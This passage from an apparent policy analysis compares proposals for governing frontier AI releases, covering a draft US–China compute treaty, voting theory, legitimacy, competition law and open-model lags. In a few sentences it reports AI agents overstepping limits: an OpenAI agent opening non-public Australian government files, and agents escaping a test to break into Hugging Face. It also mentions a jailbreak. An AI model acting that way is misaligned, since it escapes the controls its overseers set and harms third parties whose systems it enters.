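- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

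Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 such chips without supervision and requires larger clusters to be kept in monitored facilities. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models but not retrain them on a large scale.

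This would be the strongest veto in any of the six proposals, but it would be unequal. A French laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run, while France would have no say over a run in California. Countries outside the treaty could not own large clusters. Members would deny them chips and could impose sanctions. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the work by other means.

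Because both powers must agree to change the limits, China or the United States could weaken the treaty by refusing to update them. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore permit more and more capable models unless the treaty's ban on some AI research worked very well. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days if either power withheld its approval.

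The draft aims for nearly universal membership, with access to AI infrastructure and security as rewards for joining. Council seats would be negotiated separately, and the authors expect them to go to countries with significant power or some leverage over AI development. They want a small council because it can change the rules faster. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

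### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have taken a few such steps. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two official statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical apart from the American term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

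The channel is meant to keep an accident from turning into a crisis. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese infrastructure without anyone's order, Washington would need a quick and believable way to explain that it had not launched an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash could all qualify, and each would need different officials.

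Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the mechanism in September. It was still not operating days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. It is unclear whether the mechanism has started operating since.

Bessent had higher hopes for Shenzhen, where he expected the two sides to work on a direct alert channel and share methods for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That plan is the closest the dialogue has come to release decisions. But the two governments could exchange methods without sharing any results, and neither would have to hold back a model that did badly.

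Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. This goes beyond the November 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

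Even less is known to have been agreed on civilian AI. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. When a reporter asked what minimal guardrails would involve, Trump said the two had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

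None of the reported terms lets either government approve, delay or inspect the other's models. The two countries kept competing while they talked. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The same week, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, signed a declaration on protecting those chains. A Chinese spokeswoman objected that week to closed, exclusive groupings. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

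### Who would hold a veto

Only the draft treaty would give states a joint veto, and that veto mainly covers training. In the other plans with real power over releases, one government or one national body decides. A country could therefore join Belfield's partnership, pay for its data centres and still have no vote on releasing the models trained in them. A member of Amodei's coalition would also have no vote when the American regulator blocked an American model.

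The table sorts the proposals by what they could stop. Amodei's plan has two rows because the regulator and the coalition he proposes would have different powers. The last row shows what the United States and China have agreed so far.

| Body | Who decides | Veto or standards? | Path for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator (Amodei) | One government, using outside tests | Veto on releases, for four named risks | None for foreign governments |
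| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Each member government for itself | Shared standards and control of chips; no joint veto | Meet the coalition's standards |
| US standards body (Hassabis) | A US body under federal oversight | Standards at first, later a veto on the US market | No vote; other countries may adopt the standards |
| International forum (Altman) | Not specified | Standards only | Not specified |
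| Allied partnership and chip agreement (Belfield) | The US government, after consulting allies | Veto in practice, through control of chips and of the joint project | Certified states may buy chips, without a vote |
| Draft treaty (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | The United States and China, by consensus | Veto on training | Any state may join; council seats depend on negotiation |
| Private certifiers (Ball) | Each certifier for the firms that choose it | Standards only, with legal protection as the reward | The government may authorise more certifiers |
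| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Neither; warnings and an exchange of testing methods | None announced |

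## Why might a small group decide better than a large one?

Most of the proposals that would create real power over releases give the vote to one or two governments, and their supporters see this as a strength. They argue that a small body can keep up with models that change within months, keep dangerous test results secret, and leave the judgement to states that can test a model. They also expect its members to accept stricter rules than a large group would.

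### Speed, secrecy and skill

A small group may decide faster, which matters because a decision to hold back a model achieves little if it comes late. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 three weeks after OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up. Setting the rules in advance helps only partly, because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump like that the rules have to change, and every government whose consent is needed can delay the change.

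A single government can act in an evening, as Washington did with Fable 5, though a fast decision may not be a wise one. Large groups can also be quick if they settle the hard questions beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down gases called hydrofluorocarbons. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other governments were ready to agree, so governments could finish the deal relatively quickly once they were all ready.

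One argument for a small group is secrecy, because test results can themselves be dangerous. Attackers who read a report on how a model broke into a hospital's computers would learn where to look and which model to steal. They can use a flaw even after a repair is available. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. A smaller group has fewer people who could leak such a report. But WannaCry's victims were all over the world, and if the group tells too few people about a flaw, the others can't repair it.

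Secrecy is also a reason to limit who reads the test results, but it doesn't require limiting who votes. More than fifty governments took part in drafting the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and at the request of the United States they held the most sensitive talks behind closed doors (Natorski, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Leaked negotiating positions are less dangerous than leaked instructions for a break-in, but a large body could let a few vetted experts see the details and give every member a vote on their advice. The other members would have to trust those experts.

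Few states could check the advice themselves. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most regulators lack the computers and staff to test frontier models, and little independent testing happens outside a handful of AI security institutes. In 2023 Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than major AI companies spend in a week. A government without its own testers would have to rely on others' evidence when it voted, and might trade its vote for an unrelated favour.

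This is a good argument for using expert testers but a weaker one for having few voters, because a large body can hire testers too. Taken alone, it would also justify leaving the decision to the companies, which know their models best but profit from releasing them.

### What unanimity costs

If every member must consent, a larger group is less likely to agree. Suppose a group is deciding whether to hold back a model, and each member has a 90% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. The chance that all members agree is 59% (0.9⁵) for a group of five and 12% (0.9²⁰) for a group of twenty. If they could vote on a new proposal every month with the same odds, the group of five would need 1.7 months on average to agree, and the group of twenty would need 8.2.

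Other voting rules change this result, and so do shared interests. In the table, each member still agrees with a probability of 0.9. The second row assumes that members all vote the same way on half of the proposals and decide independently on the other half.

| Rule | Five members agree | Twenty members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must consent, independent views | 59% | 12% |
| Everyone must consent, views partly shared | 75% | 51% |
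| Two-thirds majority, independent views | 92% | 99.8% |
| Simple majority, independent views | 99% | over 99.9% |

Under majority voting, the larger group is slightly more likely to agree, because a few objectors can't block the proposal. But if each member had only a 0.4 probability of agreeing, the larger group would be less likely to agree: a simple majority would approve the proposal 32% of the time among five members and 13% among twenty. A large body that votes by majority follows the typical member's view more reliably than a small one, whether or not that view is right.

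Shared interests matter because unanimity depends on how many independent opinions there are. Twenty governments that vote in three blocs would agree 73% of the time, more often than five governments that each decide independently. Two rivals could agree far less often. If the United States and China each accepted half of all proposals, they would both accept a quarter of them if they decided independently, and none if each rejected whatever the other liked. A council of two therefore won't necessarily decide better than an alliance of twenty.

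A group of twenty that needs unanimity will rarely block a model if releases are allowed by default. It will also rarely approve one if releases need its permission, though someone who wants a long pause might prefer that outcome.

These figures treat each proposal as fixed. In practice, negotiators rewrite a proposal until everyone accepts it, so a large group that needs unanimity may well reach an agreement, though a weak one.

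### Can a few demand more of each other?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument for favoring small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that holding back a model costs a country $10 billion in lost sales and prevents $30 billion in damage worldwide. A country that would have suffered half of the damage saves $15 billion, so it holds the model back even if no other country contributes. If thirty countries would have suffered equally, each saves only $1 billion, so none will bear the cost alone, and each may hope that another does. Because the argument depends on each member's share of the benefit, it supports a small group of states with a lot at stake, not just any small group.

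*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues for starting an agreement with the most willing states and admitting others later. The political scientist Michael Gilligan illustrates the argument with eleven states that share a body of water, ranked from the one that wants the strictest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven vote by majority on a single limit, they end up with the one the sixth state prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the five strictest states form an agreement, they end up with the third state's preferred limit, which is much tighter. They can later admit any of the other six that become willing to accept that limit, but the limit doesn't apply to a state until that state joins.

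Gilligan shows in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this result depends on every state having the same limit. In his model, states bargain and can accept different limits. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, although the fifth state may still emit 1.34. If the four exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5. The fifth state emits 2 units again, and the other four together emit 1.47 instead of 0.84 because they no longer get the fifth state's cut in return for theirs.

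Gilligan acknowledges an important weakness in the model, which is that it lets any invited state block the treaty by refusing to sign. This stops states from staying out and enjoying the others' cuts for free, as the fifth state in his example would prefer to do.

For AI, which theory fits depends on the kind of release. A company can offer a hosted model in one country and not in another, so members can accept different limits, as Gilligan assumes. They can also accept different duties to report training runs or protect data centres. Once anyone publishes open weights, they are available to everyone, so members need a single policy, and a lax member can weaken it. Excluding that member doesn't solve the problem, because it can still publish its own weights. This is why Scher and colleagues want few states to vote on the rules and nearly all states to obey them.

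The record of past agreements is mixed. The European Community began with six states partly because others did not want to integrate as far. However, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade started in 1947 with 23 members, including India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. The Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of those gases. In AI, the United States and China alone hold a similar share of compute, so a small group could cover an unusually large share from the start.

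Later research doesn't settle the matter either. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed trade-off between depth and participation too simple and probably misleading, because an agreement can be demanding in several ways. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when states first negotiate a trade agreement, because larger groups have more varied preferences, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. A body that decides on AI releases would be negotiating its first agreement, so their argument favours starting small. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a model in which a coalition can start small and grow large. It also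 finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

### Why outsiders might join anyway

A small group that wants nearly everyone to follow its rules has to bring in states that had no part in writing them. Lloyd Gruber explained in *Ruling the World* (2000) why states sometimes join a body they wish had never existed. Two states that gain from a deal between themselves can go ahead without a third. The third can then join or stay out, but it can't restore the situation before the deal. In Gruber's account, Mexico sought free trade with the United States because Canada already had it and Mexico risked losing trade and investment.

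A chip coalition could work the same way. A country that used to buy chips freely would have to join on the coalition's terms or go without. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. Gruber's argument makes that forecast more plausible, but it means that a long list of members wouldn't show that they approve. The argument applies only if the founders can do without the outsiders. An American-led chip coalition, for example, would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

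### Deadlock and the crises that broke it

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues described global AI governance as close to impossible, and some of their reasons support using a small group. UN talks proceed by consensus, so they risk ending with whatever the least willing state will accept. Most international institutions can't enforce their decisions or keep pace with the technology.

But a central part of the deadlock is a dispute between the United States and China. The United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. A council of only these two states would still have this dispute, and each side would have a veto.

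Wilkinson and colleagues think that only a crisis may break the deadlock, and they examine three crises in other fields. The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the best evidence for concentrated authority. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to get around the usual vetoes and quickly supplied banks with cash and guarantees. However, they name three other conditions for this success: the crisis hit all major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and the institutions already existed. Keeping a body small provides none of these conditions. After the crisis, the lead on economic policy also passed from the G8 to a larger forum, the G20, although poorer countries still had little influence on the new rules.

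The response to the WannaCry attack was quick, even without an international body in charge. An independent researcher bought an internet domain name, which stopped the spread by the same evening, while companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally. The attack led to reforms in Britain but little international governance, because no institution had the authority.

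The response to Covid-19 was the failure among the three. The World Health Organization, which has nearly every state as a member, could not enforce anything, and governments acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, weak institutions and vaccine nationalism, none of which is simply a result of how many states were involved.

The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they can't isolate the effect of group size, and another case in the study counts against the idea that small groups decide better. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had members from both sides of the Cold War.

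### What large and small bodies have agreed on AI

Natorski, whose study covers events up to mid-2025, writes that universal membership of the UN's core bodies "does not appear to limit states' participation" in work on AI. This is evidence about who takes part, not how quickly or well the UN decides. Participation is uneven, because some states care less about AI or have fewer diplomats. The General Assembly adopted one resolution promoted by the United States and another promoted by China, both without a vote. Each led to its own group of supporters, with around 70 countries in the American-led group and 80 in the Chinese-led group. Natorski finds relatively few concrete results from the UN's work.

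The AI summits offer some support for keeping the group small. In 2023, 28 participants, including the United States and China, backed the declaration at Bletchley in Britain. In 2025, more than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States, which has most of the world's compute, refused because the text mentioned "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

Even so, small groups have not reached deeper agreements on AI than larger ones. In 2023 the G7, seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that each country could apply in its own way. The EU, with 27 members, passed a binding law a year later. France and Germany had weakened its rules for the largest models, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, but under the EU's majority voting neither could have vetoed the law alone.

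## What is lost when most of the world has no say?

A small group may agree more easily, but its decisions also affect states that had no part in them. Critics raise several separate objections, and the group can address one without addressing the others. If it published all its test results, for example, most of the world would still have no vote.

### Harm that crosses borders

The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It seems to apply clearly to frontier AI. Australians, for example, had no vote on how OpenAI ran an agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) that got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and opened non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed this in September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security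 risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Poorer countries may have more to lose. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, published in the Mail & Guardian, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah points out that most African countries use frontier models without producing any, yet may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks these models enable. He gives no figures, but these countries' weaker defences make the claim plausible.

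Taken literally, the principle gives too many people a vote. American interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil, yet hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should help set them. Some theorists therefore prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey a decision. By that standard, a group that only keeps its own models at home owes outsiders no vote, since it gives them no orders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not meet the standard, because its two-member council would try to stop even non-members from owning large computing clusters.

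Outsiders have a better claim to a say when the group approves a release than when it refuses one. A country doesn't normally need foreign permission to keep a product at home. But a group that approves a dangerous model exposes people elsewhere to a risk they never accepted, much like a factory that pollutes a river flowing into another country. The American ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a refusal, so outsiders had the weaker claim there.

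The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought that global democracy was infeasible, and that the consent of states was not enough because many governments don't represent their people. They argued that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also avoid serious human rights violations, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and follow its own stated goals and procedures. It must give outsiders enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its terms.

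A small council could pass this test if it held back dangerous models, explained its decisions and kept the consent of democracies, including those without a seat, such as India and Brazil. The American framework of August 2026 would have trouble passing, because outsiders can't compare the government's conduct with rules they haven't read.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied more bluntly to demands for a wider say. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the UN Security Council in September, and suggested that international bodies help countries build their own expertise. But a government doesn't need to understand how a model works to know that its hospitals will suffer if somebody misuses the model.

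### What a coalition can't see

A closed group also has a practical problem. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan argues that managing a serious risk takes verification and legitimacy, and that a coalition like the one Amodei proposes, which would share chips and align its rules, will struggle to achieve either. Inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, and some of these will be in countries the coalition doesn't trust. Satellite images and customs records can show that a foreign data centre exists, but not which model runs there or whether its operators have lost control of it.

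Ryan thinks Amodei drew the wrong lesson from nuclear weapons. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as allies.

Ryan considers a counter-argument that he says Amodei's essay leaves out. Negotiators spent about a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan concludes that work on verification for AI should begin early. Starting early doesn't fully answer the objection, since the convention already had broad membership and still ended up without inspections. Even membership with inspections isn't always enough. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites while running a secret weapons programme that came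 to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. Bringing a state in gives inspectors a right to ask that they otherwise lack, but the state can still hide things.

Amodei has since moved some way towards Ryan's position. At the Security Council in September, he proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). As reported, these proposals would not give other states a vote on releases.

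Ryan's point about legitimacy is harder to answer with better technology. He notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. He argues that a coalition claiming authority because its members are democracies weakens that claim if it writes the rules without other countries. Countries that joined later would be accepting rules already written.

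### Safety as a barrier to rivals

The members of a closed group may also use safety rules to protect their own industry. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, makes this argument about Amodei's domestic proposals. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing and compliance, so mandatory tests would cost it little extra, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers would face new costs. The rules would also make Anthropic's reputation for safety worth more to investors just before a possible stock market listing.

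Fudan is a Chinese university, and Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips, so the authors have their own reasons for suspicion. Their argument also applies less to small developers than they suggest. Amodei would test only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which most start-ups and universities can't afford. The costs would fall on well-funded challengers, though these are the competitors that matter most to Anthropic.

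Yao and Guo concede that safety and commercial interests can reinforce each other. A rule can be good even when companies profit from it, as aircraft makers do when certification makes passengers willing to fly. They also observe that moving closer to the government didn't protect Anthropic, which had to switch off its newest models for all customers the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

The worry has a precedent. In 1980 a private American association that writes fire safety rules was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes, who said the plastic ones were a fire hazard, recruited new members to vote against the proposal, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the largest steel pipe maker was not immune from competition law for packing the meeting.

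Competition law is stricter still with rivals that agree to withhold something from customers. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not let competitors decide that competition was dangerous. EU law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three had the technology to do better.

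If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed among themselves to delay their best models, they would therefore take a legal risk, even with good motives. Agreeing on how to measure a danger would be much safer legally than agreeing on launch dates. Supporters of coordination can reply that governments should order the delay or exempt it by law. That would protect the companies legally, but it would also remove a protection for everyone else, because competition law constrains companies much more than governments acting as regulators. A closed body of states could hold back products that compete with its members' own, and foreign customers would probably have no court in which to challenge this.

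### Companies that choose between countries

A company that decides who gets a model first also chooses between countries. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages so that people could study its effects. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic picked the first users of its model Mythos. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, sees this as a consolidation of staged release. But the choice of partners matters more when the model can find flaws in other people's computers, because whoever gets it early could attack systems that nobody has repaired yet.

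Suppose two rival governments claim to rule the same country, and both ask for the model to protect the country's power grid. The company can recognise one of them, help both or leave the grid exposed. It must also decide whether to keep helping an allied democracy that starts locking up its opposition. Diplomats make such decisions for a government that voters can remove, but voters have no such power over the company. Altman seemed to accept this problem when he told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

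But a company with a dangerous model has to choose who gets it. If it releases the model to everyone, attackers get it at the same time as defenders, and if it keeps the model to itself, the flaws stay unfixed. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons to grade access, for example by giving the most powerful versions only to vetted experts. She objects that outsiders don't know who sets the tiers or by what criteria, and that those denied access have no clear way to appeal.

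If Washington makes the choice, American voters can hold their government to account, but a hospital in Madrid is still subject to a foreign decision-maker. Hurel contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the published powers in the EU AI Act. She also fears that the US government will shape what the companies offer. Without shared standards, each company negotiates with officials alone, and a company that the government has labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse.

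### Mistakes that nobody notices

If a closed body releases a dangerous model, the victims will eventually notice, but its mistake in withholding a harmless one may never be discovered, because nobody outside can use the model to show that it was harmless. A secretive body that errs on the side of caution will therefore look more successful than it is and have little opportunity to learn otherwise.

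The tests can be wrong. The companies acknowledge, as RUSI points out, that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that the results depend on the software around the model and on chance. During the Fable 5 ban, a group of technology and security executives could not check whether the jailbreak that led to the ban was serious. They asked the US government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks.

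Restrictions can also cause problems that only people outside the deciding group notice. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. He has a commercial interest in open models, but the example is still useful because safeguards meant to stop attackers had hindered a defender.

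A body that keeps its test results secret could still let vetted insiders review its work. Such reviewers catch mistakes, but they depend on what officials show them. The secret American court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The inspector general also worked inside the government, but published the findings, so outsiders could judge both the officials and the court.

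### Who got to speak at the Security Council

The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 itself led to a dispute about exclusion. France, which held the presidency that month, had convened it as the first session devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. In an article for IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD complains that, apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was the only briefer from outside the industry. The organisers could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

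The list of briefers supports the complaint. The day before the meeting, a French official named Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as briefers, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that two Chinese companies would also brief the Council. Those companies were not on the official's list, and more company speakers would not have answered the complaint anyway.

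Earlier meetings were less dominated by industry. In 2023 the briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists the 2025 briefers as Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. The share of briefers who were company executives went from one in three to none, and then to three in four.

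A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* indirectly gave the best defence of the line-up. The meeting was meant to highlight how a loss of control over AI could threaten international security. International security is the Council's job, and the people who build the systems know a lot about that risk. The IPS Journal article treats this narrow mandate as part of the problem because it kept jobs, inequality and mental health off the agenda.

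Governments from the Global South did speak as members of the Council. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). But the Council has only 15 members, and five of them are permanent and hold a veto. Interest in AI extends well beyond the Council. In the General Assembly's debate that week, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

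### What citizens accept

Surveys can help show whether the public minds exclusion. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. It tested how the procedures and results of the Security Council, the UN's climate convention and the International Monetary Fund affected people's belief that these organisations used their authority properly. People cared whether an organisation was democratic, competent and fair, both in how it worked and in what it achieved.

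Good results could therefore win a closed body some acceptance, but people would probably still care how it decides. Dellmuth and colleagues also describe a study by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, which found that citizens regard environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society takes part. Another study they describe, by Tana Johnson, found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. However, fewer features of an organisation mattered to people in security policy than in economic policy. If governments persuade the public that AI releases are a security matter, a closed body may meet less resistance.

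The best recent evidence on AI itself comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose a proposal about 56% of the time if it put safety first and 44% if it put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only roughly three points each.

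These results only modestly support critics of closed groups. A club of seven democracies and a UN agency with 193 members would both count as international, so the experiment doesn't show whether people object to exclusion. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American governments, which are best placed to form a closed body, therefore seem to face the least pressure at home to share its power.

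## How long could a closed group hold back a capability?

A group that refuses to release a model holds back the capability only until someone outside the group builds an equally good model. The best evidence on how long that takes compares closed models, most of them American, with open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and measured how far back they had to go to find a date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. They scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and generously counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. When they required the open model's central estimate to be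 higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who use outside hosting firms may get a degraded version of an open model.

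The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) avoided that problem by running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it set up itself. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, on which the model did worse.

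*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

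A model's strong result on one kind of task can give the wrong impression of its ability on another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). But Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models exploited an average of 20 well enough to run any code, while Kimi K3 exploited none to that level.

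The table adds newer figures, including one from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and one from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best on each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
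| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the testers used different tasks and different standards for a tie. For a general capability, four to eight months is a reasonable range.

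### What a hold can gain

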